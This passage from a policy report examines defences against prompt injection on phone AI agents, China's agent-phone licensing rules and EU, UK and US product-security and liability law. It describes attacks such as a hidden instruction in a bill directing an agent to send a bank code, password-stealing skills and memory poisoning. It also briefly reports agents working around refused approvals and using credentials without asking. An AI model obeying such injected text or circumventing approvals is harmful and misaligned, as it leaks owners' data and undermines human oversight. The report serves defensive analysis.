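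Some indirect evidence suggests that the way an agent gets its tools affects how often attacks succeed. INFUSE took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded on an agent with only a shell, and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that offer more structured tools. Of these, 22.4% succeeded again. The tools can't explain the whole drop, because some attacks would probably have failed on a second try anyway and the products differ in other ways. The tests also didn't involve agents operating phones.

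Android's restrictions on app functions and screen control limit which assistant can act and where, as do Apple's App Intents. Neither shows whether a stranger's message caused an action inside a permitted app.

Test results from other kinds of agents may not apply to phone agents. Deivasigamani and colleagues point out that most tests of defences place injections in documents, web pages or tool results, while an Android agent may also receive them through an accessibility service. A filter that has not been trained or tested on the contents of notifications or hidden buttons may perform worse on a phone than it did in published tests.

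### Protected hardware

Most sandboxes depend on the operating system, so they offer little protection once an attacker controls it. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the processor to isolate the parts of an agent. The agent runtime, the model and each third-party app run in separate virtual machines, whose memory the operating system can't read. Before sending secrets or code to one of these machines, a company receives a signed statement showing which software is running there. The machines then communicate through protected shared memory.

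The system relies on a feature of Arm's newer processor designs. Android already supports isolated virtual machines, but Abdollahi and colleagues explain that the security of these machines depends on the hypervisor, the software that manages them, rather than on hardware.

No processor with the Arm feature AgenTEE needs was on sale when the researchers built it, so they used a prototype on a small circuit board. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models. Running the agent in AgenTEE took at most 5.15% longer than running it as ordinary programs. One chatbot request took 290 seconds instead of 278, so the results are a better guide to the relative delay than to how fast a phone would be.

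AgenTEE mainly protects companies' models, code and passwords from one another and from the operating system. The researchers didn't test it against prompt injection. A hidden instruction in a text message would reach the model through the protected memory, and the model could still follow it. AgenTEE might make such attacks harder to prepare by hiding the agent's private instructions, which can help attackers write better injections.

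### Asking the user

Some of the evidence on user confirmation comes from accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users chose this setting because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports belong to both groups. People seldom report accidents that a confirmation prevented, so these numbers can't show how often confirmation works.

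In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, and a runtime that stops asking after several approvals could be wrongly treating them as a sign of trust. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, since agents often look for another way to complete the task.

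People who check an agent's work can still miss its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors without any visible failure. Participants who missed these errors were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, or misread evidence that something was wrong. The study didn't test attacks, but an attacker would also try to make a harmful action look normal.

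Tests without real human approvers can make confirmation look more effective than it is. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) added an approval layer to OpenClaw and tried 47 attack scenarios, but left tests with real human approvers for later. OpenClaw alone stopped between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model, and the best result with the approval layer was 91.5%. Every setup stopped less than a third of attempts to escape the sandbox.

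Better approval requests might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products ask the user to approve one command at a time and say little about what it does. Some let the user approve a whole plan, which interrupts them less. Adjusting the checks to the risk of each action is the only approach that is expected to combine few interruptions with high security, but the review found no product that used it.

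Researchers have also proposed changes to what users see when they are asked to approve an action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties approval to an action's real effect, so that a misled agent can't describe a harmful action as harmless. In its tests, which used automated approvers, some attacks still succeeded through web requests that needed no approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined effect, because steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

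### Combining defences

In *AGENTWARD*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a five-layer defence for OpenClaw. The first layer checks skills and settings when the agent starts, the second checks text that tools return, and the third guards the agent's memory files. The fourth uses a language model to review the agent's responses, and the fifth blocks commands that match dangerous patterns. The layers share warnings, so a suspicion too weak to justify blocking a skill can lead to stricter checks later.

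The researchers followed two attacks through the layers. In the first, a skill has a harmless description but contains disguised instructions to steal passwords. The first layer detects the mismatch and issues a warning. When the agent later plans to read a sensitive file during an unrelated programming task, the fourth layer flags the plan as outside the user's request, and the fifth blocks the action. In the second attack, a web page contains text meant to make the agent save malicious instructions in its memory. If the second layer misses them, the third can stop the agent from saving them, which also protects later sessions.

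These cases show how the layers should work together, but Zhang and colleagues don't report success rates, false alarms or delays. If three layers each missed 20% of attacks independently, 0.8% would get past all three (0.2³), but real layers may miss the same attacks. For example, an injection that looks like an ordinary bill could get past both the filter and the model that reviews the agent's plan. Combining layers helps most when they work differently, such as a filter that checks the text and a fixed rule that limits who can receive messages.

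### One hidden instruction and who can stop it

Suppose a phone receives a text message containing a genuine-looking €64 electricity bill and a hidden instruction to send the owner's latest bank code to the sender. The owner asks the phone's agent to read the messages and pay the bill. Without defences, an agent that follows the hidden instruction finds the code in another message and sends it. The table adds defences to this phone one at a time.

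| Defence | What happens to the hidden instruction | Who has to provide the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The model probably ignores it, but a better-written version may work | Model developer |
| Filter | The filter removes it if it looks like a command, but may miss it if it looks like part of the bill | Agent developer |
| Separate plan | The plan has no step for sending a message, so the code stays on the phone | Agent developer |
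| Sandbox | The agent can still send the code if the sandbox allows messaging | Agent developer or system vendor |
| Permission rules | The runtime refuses to message an unknown number | Agent developer, or system vendor for rules that cover every agent |
| App functions | The runtime can see the recipient and text, but needs a rule to block them | System vendor and app developers |
| Protected hardware | The instruction reaches the model and works as before | Chip designer, manufacturer and system vendor |
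| Confirmation | The owner can refuse if the request shows the recipient and the code | Agent developer, with the user's attention |

Users have the fewest options. They can choose a different agent, turn off an agent's access to messages or read each request carefully, but they can't retrain the model or see everything the agent has read. A developer that builds an agent on another company's model can add filters and rules around the model, but can't give its agent a system permission that Android reserves for preloaded assistants or impose its rules on other agents on the phone.

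Some defences need several parties to act. The agent developer has to separate the plan from the data, but this works much better when the agent can call functions, which the system vendor has to support and each app developer has to declare. If the electricity supplier's app offers none, the agent has to control the screen instead, where the protected agent completed far fewer tasks and a fake banner could still mislead it.

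## China's rules for devices sold with agents

A phone manufacturer can let an agent control the screen without asking the developers of the other apps on the phone. In China, this led to a public dispute between the companies behind one phone's agent and those behind its apps. The industry ministry has since set rules for manufacturers, agent developers and app stores.

### The dispute over the Doubao phone

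In December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a handset from Nubia, a brand of the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. The assistant read the screen and used INJECT_EVENTS, the Android permission for system-level input, to operate other apps. Android reserves this permission for software that carries the system's own signature, so ByteDance needed ZTE's help.

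Within days, users reported that Tencent's WeChat had logged them out when the assistant operated it. Tencent pointed to its existing security checks, and ByteDance turned off the assistant's control of WeChat. Some shopping, payment and banking apps also restricted the assistant. ByteDance then limited what the assistant could do in financial apps and some games, but maintained that it acted only with the owner's authorisation.

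The app companies had real security concerns. A payment app's fraud checks look for signs that someone other than the owner is operating the phone. Inserted taps are one such sign, whether they come from an agent or from malware. Screenshots of a chat also contain messages from people who never agreed to share them with an agent developer. Liu and colleagues later used ultrasound to make a Doubao phone share its live location, which suggests that the owner's authorisation is not enough to keep such an agent safe.

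But the restrictions also protected the app companies' business. Tencent and Alibaba have their own AI assistants, and both earn money from the time people spend in their apps. When an agent compares prices across several shops and places the order, its user doesn't see the advertisements. The security argument would be more convincing if an app company set the same limits for its own agent, and if it blocked other companies' agents from making payments but still let them search for products.

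ByteDance and ZTE returned with a commercial phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. The ministry licensed it on 1 September 2026, according to 人民網日本語版's *世界初AIエージェントスマホがネットワーク接続許可を取得 9月発売* (2026), an article on the Japanese site of the newspaper People's Daily. ZTE's Ni Fei said the agent's permissions are limited in layers and that it asks for clear confirmation before sensitive actions such as payments and social media posts. The article contains no test results to support these claims.

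The ministry licensed four more agent phones on 29 September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026). Three are from Honor's Magic 9 series, and the fourth is the STEPX Neo, from a subsidiary of the model developer StepFun. The ministry therefore licensed all five phones before it published its rules for agents.

### Devices and agents covered

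Chinese authorities issued opinions on agents in May 2026 and guidelines for deploying them in July. Phones already needed a network access licence to connect to China's public telecom networks. On 6 November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added an examination of pre-installed agents to the licensing process.

周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports for the state news agency Xinhua that the notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology covers network access, updates, distribution and matching agents to devices. It applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices sold with an agent. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily website article reposted by 东方财富网, adds the definition of an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.

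Ordinary computers are not on the list. The rules concern telecom devices, so a laptop that connects only through Wi-Fi probably falls outside them. A laptop with its own mobile connection is harder to classify, and so are some wearables. For example, if smart glasses have no mobile connection and use an agent that runs on the owner's phone, it isn't obvious that the glasses count as a telecom device or that the agent is pre-installed on them.

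Installing OpenClaw on a laptop doesn't bring the laptop under the rules. On phones, however, some of the duties extend to agents that owners add later. *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, quotes a passage calling for identity codes on agents "used on" a device, which is broader than agents sold with it. App stores also have duties when they distribute agents. An agent downloaded from a project's own website would avoid the store's checks, and its owner would have to judge its safety alone.

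### One phone's route to market

The table combines the November reports and applies them to a manufacturer that wants to sell a phone with another company's agent on it. The reports don't name a responsible party for every step, so the entries marked "probably" are inferences from who applies for the licence or builds the agent.

| Step | Responsible party | What that party has to do |
|---|---|---|
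| Compatibility testing | Agent developer | Test the agent with each type of device and operating system, and list the compatible models on its settings page |
| Compatibility check for the licence | Manufacturer, probably | Have the phone and agent verified together during network access testing |
| Fraud-risk assessment | Manufacturer, probably | Have the phone assessed for its potential use in fraud and tested for its ability to prevent it |
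| Identity code | Agent developer, probably | Give the agent a unique code based on national standards |
| Network access licence | Ministry, then manufacturer | The ministry grants the licence; the manufacturer keeps the phones it sells consistent with the one approved |
| Over-the-air update | Manufacturer, then ministry | The manufacturer files a plan; the ministry organises an expert review |
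| App distribution | App store | Offer each phone only compatible agents, and ask app developers whether agents may operate their apps |

The list of compatible models comes from *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), 东方财富网's repost of a Shanghai Securities News article. Testing the agent and the phone together makes sense because the same agent can be much safer in one setup than in another. Deivasigamani and colleagues found this when they changed only the model.

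A compatible agent may still be insecure, though. For example, it could open every app correctly but obey instructions hidden in a text message. 周 says companies must improve how they manage permissions, network and data security, and the way agents carry out tasks, among other things, but none of the November reports describes a test method or a pass mark for these.

The fraud assessment is more relevant to attacks on agents. In the electricity-bill example, testers might check whether the agent notices that a bill's account number doesn't belong to the supplier. It is unclear from the reports whether they also hide instructions in the bill. An agent could recognise every common scam aimed at people and still follow such instructions.

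The duties also affect companies differently depending on who supplies the agent. Yicai Global reports that Honor added an agent framework to its own operating system, so the company that applies for the licence also controls much of the agent's software. ZTE's Nubia phone uses ByteDance's assistant, so ZTE would have to answer for the product's consistency even though another company supplies the part most likely to change. ZTE would presumably need a contract requiring ByteDance to announce changes in advance.

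### Identity codes

A unique code is meant to let others verify which agent they are dealing with and trace what it did. The codes are part of seven national standards for connecting agents, published in the first half of 2026. According to 东方财富网's 12 November article, the standards cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents are described, find each other, interact and call tools.

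If the electricity supplier's app received such a code with a payment request, the supplier could refuse an agent it didn't recognise. It could also record which agent made the payment, which would help in a dispute between the owner, the bank and the agent developer. This works best when the agent calls a function that the app declares. If the agent operates the app through the screen instead, the phone's system software would have to pass on the code separately.

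The code would not stop a confused deputy attack, such as a stranger's message tricking the owner's agent into paying the wrong account. The payment would come from a genuine agent with a valid code, so investigators would also need a record of the text the agent read before it acted.

How much traceability reduces privacy depends on what the code identifies. A code shared by every copy of a product would reveal little about an individual owner, but would also be of limited use in tracing one bad payment. If each installed copy had its own code and showed it to every app, companies could link one person's messages, taxi rides and purchases. The November reports call the code "unique" but don't specify whether it belongs to a product, a version or a single copy, or who may look up the owner behind it.

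### Updates after the sale

An agent can change a lot after the ministry approves the phone. 东方财富网's 12 November article quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as saying that regulators can decide whether an app may enter a store, but that agents learn, change and call other agents, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible.

The ministry therefore regulates updates as well as new phones, and the press accounts differ on how.

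| Account | Before the update | After the update | When users may get the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 周, 6 November | A plan, expert review and consultation | Nothing mentioned | After the review |
| 东方财富网, 7 November | A plan filed with the ministry, with the timing, scale, groups of users and safeguards | Nothing mentioned | After filing and assessment |
| 东方财富网, 12 November | A plan filed with the ministry | A report, then expert review and consultation | After the review |

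All three accounts include a plan before the update. The 12 November account is the most detailed, but its order of steps seems odd, because the manufacturer finishes the update before it may formally offer the service. Most likely, the manufacturer runs a trial first. It would file a plan, send the new agent to a limited group of users and report the results, which experts would review before everyone else gets the agent. That would explain why the plan has to state the scale of the update and the groups of users. It would also fit the shorter accounts, which may leave out the report.

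A different rule in the 每日经济新闻 passage requires manufacturers to report a "major change" in a device to the ministry and to put the device through network access testing as required. The passage doesn't define "major". Replacing the language model could change an agent's behaviour more than a new camera would, even though the phone would look the same.

Shanghai Securities News reports that some manufacturers used to release new functions before filing the paperwork. Review before release would stop a company from quietly giving an agent access to payments on millions of phones, but it could also delay the repair of a known flaw. OpenClaw's volunteers fixed the code behind the one-click attack in about two days. If a fix like that had to wait two weeks for expert review, attackers could use the flaw in the meantime.

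The size of this problem is unclear because none of the three accounts mentions a deadline for the experts or a faster procedure for urgent fixes. The rule applies to agent updates sent over the air "and by other means", which might include changes on the agent developer's servers, such as the one Google made to block the notification attack on Gemini. A filter that needs retraining every week would be hard to maintain if each new version had to wait for a panel of experts.

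The ministry could reduce the delay by letting fixes that only remove a permission or block an attack go out immediately, with a report afterwards. The report would be useful because even a security fix can introduce a new flaw. An update that gives an agent a new ability to spend money could still wait for the review.

### App developers' consent

The notice requires app stores to encourage developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents operate their apps. An agent may not force access to an app without that agreement, so an app whose developer never answers is closed to agents.

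This gives app developers more control than they have over Gemini's screen automation. It also settles much of the Doubao dispute in favour of companies like Tencent. The reports use a Chinese term for "calling" an app, which could mean only requests from one program to another. But a rule that left out inserted taps would not cover the method that caused the dispute.

Requiring developers' consent helps security somewhat. If a bank refuses all agents, a hidden instruction in a text message can't make a compliant agent open the bank's app. But a developer's consent, like a user's permission, covers the whole app. A messaging app that accepts agents for reading a bill also accepts them for forwarding a bank code, unless the developer can limit the declaration to certain actions. The reports don't mention such limits.

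The rule also gives large apps more power. Someone whose family and employer use WeChat can't easily leave it if it refuses agents, while a torch app is easy to replace. Tencent could refuse every outside agent and offer its own inside WeChat, and a small agent developer would have little bargaining power. Owners who find touchscreens hard to use would lose the most, since an agent might be their easiest way to operate the app.

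App companies can reasonably answer part of this objection by saying that they often have to deal with the customer after a mistaken order or payment, so they have an interest in deciding which agents may make them. A fairer version of the rule might let them refuse agents that fail a published security test but require them to treat all agents that pass equally, including their own. There is no sign in the November reports that the ministry has set such a condition.

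### Binding duties and open dates

The duties differ in strength. In the passage that 每日经济新闻 quotes, phones with agents "must" go through compatibility verification, and manufacturers are required to keep them consistent after licensing. Agents only "should refer to" the national standards when they receive an identity code. App stores have to encourage declarations, but app developers don't appear to be required to make them.

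The ministry enforces its rules mainly through the licence. A manufacturer that skips the tests risks losing access to the Chinese market. An agent developer that sells no phones has no such licence, so the ministry has to regulate it through the manufacturer or the app store. Stores may not offer an agent for phones that are incompatible with it. If an agent already on sale hasn't passed the compatibility tests or has security problems, its developer must fix it by a deadline or the store removes it.

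None of the November reports gives a start date for the duties or a transition period. They also do not specify whether the five phones that already had licences need new tests. Those phones will probably come under the new procedure at their first major agent update, if not before.

A mandatory national standard could turn the general duties into specific tests. Xiang Ligang, the head of a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that independent security audits should become a mandatory standard for network access. He also wants agents to process data on the device where possible and to delete any data sent to the cloud once it has been used. These are his own proposals, and the November reports include no draft or date for an official standard.

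### The case for approval before sale

Buyers can't examine an agent's permissions, filters and update process in a shop, but a testing laboratory can examine the agent together with the phone and its operating system. Fixing a design flaw also costs the manufacturer less before the phones are sold. Approval produces a record of what the manufacturer promised, which investigators could compare with the phone's later behaviour.

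Records of what an agent does matter because some failures leave few other traces. On the day the ministry published its notice, a Chinese industrial internet research institute issued a list of ten risks from agents. One is that an agent finds more powerful credentials and uses them without asking the user, which "produces no approval record" and could result in the agent deleting data. A test before sale could check whether the phone keeps a log that the agent can't alter. Pirch and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied lacked this protection.

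The economist Zhu Keli expects the rules to raise development and production costs slightly at first, and later to drive unsafe products off the market. The increase may be larger for companies that make few phones. If testing and filing cost two million yuan per model, they would add two yuan to the price of each phone in a run of a million, but 200 yuan in a run of 10,000. Large manufacturers could absorb the cost more easily than a new company whose unusual design might be safer.

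The ministry also has reasons to approve phones. The Chinese government wants new smart devices and agents to reach more than 90% of their potential users by 2030, and the ministry presents the notice partly as a way to increase consumer spending. Chinese smartphone shipments fell by 4.2% in the first half of 2026, to about 134 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Yicai Global, which left manufacturers looking for new selling points. Publishing the test methods and results would let outsiders judge whether the ministry had put safety first.

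Experiments by Kurakin and colleagues showed that even a strict test becomes outdated as better attackers appear. A phone could pass in September and become vulnerable by the spring without any change to its software. The ministry would then need to keep testing phones already in use, but the procedures in the November reports start only when a manufacturer applies for a licence, changes the device or updates the agent.

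A manufacturer that never updates its agent would therefore avoid further review. The reports mention no minimum support period, so the rules, as described, regulate the updates a company chooses to send but don't require it to send any. European update duties instead address the concern that manufacturers stop supplying fixes while people are still using their devices.

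## Product-security and liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for almost all hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. It has no special rules for AI agents but covers many of them as ordinary software. The Act has required companies to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. A separate EU directive determines when a manufacturer must compensate someone harmed by a defective product.

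### Which agents count as products

The Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A phone and the agent on it can therefore have different manufacturers. According to the law firm CMS, a business that builds someone else's AI model into its own product becomes the manufacturer of that product.

An agent that runs on the owner's phone or laptop is the kind of software the Act covers. Software that runs remotely usually isn't covered, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July. Agents in a data centre, such as Anthropic's Claude Duet, may or may not be covered, depending on how the owner uses them. If the owner uses the agent through an app that can't work without the developer's servers, the server software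 counts as part of the product. If the owner uses only a browser, the same agent probably isn't covered.

When a small developer's agent relies on another company's cloud model, the model is probably not part of the product, because the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The developer still has to consider the model in its risk assessment, even without being able to inspect it. CMS warns that an update by the model's provider can suddenly change a product's security assumptions.

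The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) includes an example that treats a fitness tracker and its phone app as one product. By the same reasoning, smart glasses and their companion app would be one product, and the manufacturer would have to assess the link between them. The experiments on wearables did not test that link.

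### Duties from design to the end of support

| Stage | What the manufacturer has to do | What this could mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Assess the risks of intended and foreseeable use, and protect commands from manipulation the user hasn't authorised | Plan for instructions hidden in messages |
| Sale | Supply secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities; state the month and year when support ends | Justify a sandbox that is off by default |
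| Use | Test regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and free of charge, and separate security fixes from new functions where feasible | Let the owner install a better filter without a new payment function |
| Attack | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and inform affected users | Tell owners which messages or settings to check |
| End of support | Notify users where feasible | Warn that the agent will get no more fixes |

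The EU lets manufacturers of most products assess their own compliance and attach the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. China, by contrast, examines agent phones before sale. The EU applies stricter procedures to "important" products, which include operating systems, password managers and "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". A phone agent isn't clearly on that list. Classification depends on a product's core function, so a phone agent that can also turn on the lights might not qualify, even if an assistant sold mainly to control a home might.

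The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must be at least five years unless they are likely to use it for less. It also covers components, so a phone manufacturer that preinstalls another company's agent must make sure someone fixes the agent. A software manufacturer may stop fixing an older version after a substantial change, but only if users can move to the latest version without extra cost. It would have to keep fixing the old version if the new one needed a newer phone.

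The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to CMS. Manufacturers may have little time to apply the detailed technical standards, because the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page schedules more of them for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full.

### Prompt injection as a vulnerability

The European Union defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that may obey a stranger's text message seems to fit that definition easily. This is a problem because products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an attacker could use effectively in practice.

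Taken literally, this might keep every current agent off the market, because attacks occasionally succeeded even against Claude Opus 5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan benchmark. The opposite reading is that obeying text is how language models work and so can't be a flaw. That would exempt the best-known weakness of agents from a law that requires manufacturers to protect commands from manipulation.

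The Act bases these requirements on the risk assessment, so a more plausible reading starts there. Orrick reports that the Commission accepts some remaining risk, as long as the manufacturer has reduced it enough to meet the requirements. If no available measure can do that, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. An agent developer therefore wouldn't have to make the model immune, but might have to stop the agent from messaging unknown numbers after it has read a stranger's text. Another law firm, Freshfields, reports in *Product Risks Today* (2026) that under the guidance, cost and commercial strategy alone don't justify leaving a known vulnerability in place.

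CMS treats indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability that typically arises when a company integrates a model, rather than in the model itself. This view puts the duty on the agent developer, who controls the tools and permission rules. But the model also matters, because Deivasigamani and colleagues made one agent much safer by changing only its model.

Authorities could treat an agent's general susceptibility to prompt injection as a risk to limit, and each specific attack path as a vulnerability to fix. SafeBreach's notification attack on Gemini used one such path, which Google could block without solving prompt injection as a whole. The Act doesn't make this distinction itself, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

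The duty to report a vulnerability is narrower than the duty to fix one. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, so neither a researcher's demonstration nor an attack blocked by a filter counts. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

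How much a developer must report depends heavily on what counts as one vulnerability. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, updated in October 2026, says manufacturers needn't report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September. If an agent's general susceptibility to attack were a single vulnerability, one old attack might excuse its developer from reporting all the later ones. If each new wording of an attack were a separate vulnerability, the developer of a popular agent might have to file reports every day, and ENISA's reporting platform launched without a way to submit them automatically. Reporting each attack path once would avoid both problems.

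A successful theft could also be reportable as a severe incident, even if the developer does not think it involved a "vulnerability". An incident is severe if it affects a product's ability to protect sensitive data, and the Act sets no minimum number of victims. But the duty to report applies only once the developer knows about the incident. The developer may never learn of a theft if the agent runs entirely on its owner's laptop and sends nothing back, although that design is good for privacy.

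### When an update makes a new product

Gemini's screen automation reached the Pixel 10 after many people had bought the phone. Under the Act, such an update could be a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. One of the Act's examples is a new input element in an app that requires the manufacturer to check the input. Letting an agent act on strangers' messages seems a much bigger change.

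After a substantial modification, the manufacturer has to assess the product again as if it were new, although Orrick notes that it needn't repeat tests on unaffected parts. A security update that lowers the risk without changing the product's purpose isn't a substantial modification, so the manufacturer can release it immediately. This exemption wouldn't cover a new payment function included in the same download.

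Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the design and support duties only if someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. Even then, according to Orrick, the guidance doesn't require the manufacturer to bring the whole product into compliance. The reporting duty already covers older products, modified or not.

An owner who installs an agent on their phone doesn't become a manufacturer, because they don't supply the modified phone to anyone else. A shop might become one if it sold phones with OpenClaw already installed and granted broad permissions.

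### Free and open-source agents

An agent that is free to use can still be a commercial product. If a company earns money from related services, or requires personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security or compatibility, it generally has a manufacturer's full duties. Open-source software that nobody monetises is mostly exempt, and Orrick reports that a donation link on the project's website doesn't normally remove the exemption.

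An individual who publishes a free open-source agent therefore has no duties under the Act. OpenClaw now belongs to a foundation, which might count as an "open-source software steward". The Act uses this term for an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and, from 11 December 2027, report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop. It doesn't have to provide five years of support, and authorities can't fine it under the Act.

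If a phone manufacturer builds OpenClaw into its own product, the manufacturer takes on the full duties for that product. It must also report any flaw it finds in OpenClaw to the project and share any fix it has written.

The Act does not fit skills well. A marketplace such as ClawHub does not become a distributor merely by hosting software on an open repository. The Act defines software as computer code, so a skill that contains only written instructions may not count as software, even though an agent can follow it much like a program. The developer of a commercial agent would still have to consider malicious skills as a foreseeable risk.

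### Compensation for defects

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so it can cover a browser-based agent that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. In a country that misses the deadline, an owner generally can't sue a company under the directive itself.

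Under the older law, courts judged a product as it was when it went on the market. Freshfields explains that under the new directive, a manufacturer can remain responsible while it controls the product, typically because it can send updates. It can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for one that remains because it didn't supply a security update when it could have.

The attacker's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, although an owner's failure to install an update may. Contract terms can't exclude liability, so Google's statement that users are responsible for Gemini's actions wouldn't by itself defeat a claim. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard to use for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly since 2022.

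The main obstacle to compensation for a data leak is the directive's list of harms. The list covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Privacy violations and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own. A manufacturer might therefore have to pay for family photos that an agent deleted, but usually not for photos that it sent to a stranger.

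The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more useful for leaked data. It lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from a company that decides how to process their data and breaks its duties. The Court of Justice has ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove inadequate security, but the company has to prove that its security was appropriate. The same leak may require a separate report to a data protection authority. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the reporting laws have different thresholds and recipients.

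### The AI Act's chain of duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority. For a phone agent, these are usually the model developer, the agent developer and the operator. An employer that gives its staff an agent is a deployer, but the Act's definition excludes people who use one for private purposes, so an agent on a personal phone often has no deployer with legal duties.

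Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks continuously and maintain appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because its provider intends it for use in certain areas, such as education or the justice system.

Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. An agent advertised for sorting job applications could therefore be high-risk, while one offered only for paying bills and shopping probably wouldn't be. In June 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on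 the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder to divide responsibility in this way. A model provider can't foresee every risk that arises when someone connects its model to particular tools, and an agent developer depends on the model provider for information about the model's weaknesses. A 2026 amendment helps when a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That company becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must give it documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

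Providers of the most capable models have further duties even if no high-risk system uses their model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, including by testing models with tools. Providers who follow it must assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Stealing one owner's messages through an agent doesn't clearly fall under any of these, although providers may also have to assess other large-scale risks.

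### Britain and the United States

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to consumer devices since April 2024. Its security rules ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. They set no minimum length for that period. The rules cover phones but not most laptops, and they don't cover an agent that the owner installs later.

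British product liability still rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was written for physical goods. It is doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts as a product, and the Act doesn't cover leaks of private data. Victims of a leak would have a better chance under the UK GDPR.

The United States has no general federal security law for consumer devices. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, for example if a company promises security that it doesn't provide. The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 covers devices that federal agencies buy or use.

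California has required "reasonable security features" in connected devices since 2020, and Oregon has a similar law. California's law covers phones with a built-in agent better than phones to which the owner adds one, because it imposes no duty on manufacturers for unaffiliated software that users choose to add. It also doesn't require app stores to check compliance. Only public authorities can enforce the law, so victims can't sue under it.

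Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. That case concerned a death, whereas someone who suffers only financial loss usually has to rely on other claims, such as breach of contract. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

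### A leak two years after purchase

Suppose the owner of a two-year-old phone asks its agent to read the day's messages. A hidden instruction in one message causes the agent to send a private medical letter to a stranger. The EU duties that apply depend on when that individual phone was first supplied on the EU market. The table assumes this was the month of purchase.

| Purchase | Leak | Design and support duties | Duty to report | New liability rules |
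|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| January 2027 | January 2029 | Only after a substantial modification | Yes | Yes |
| January 2028 | January 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

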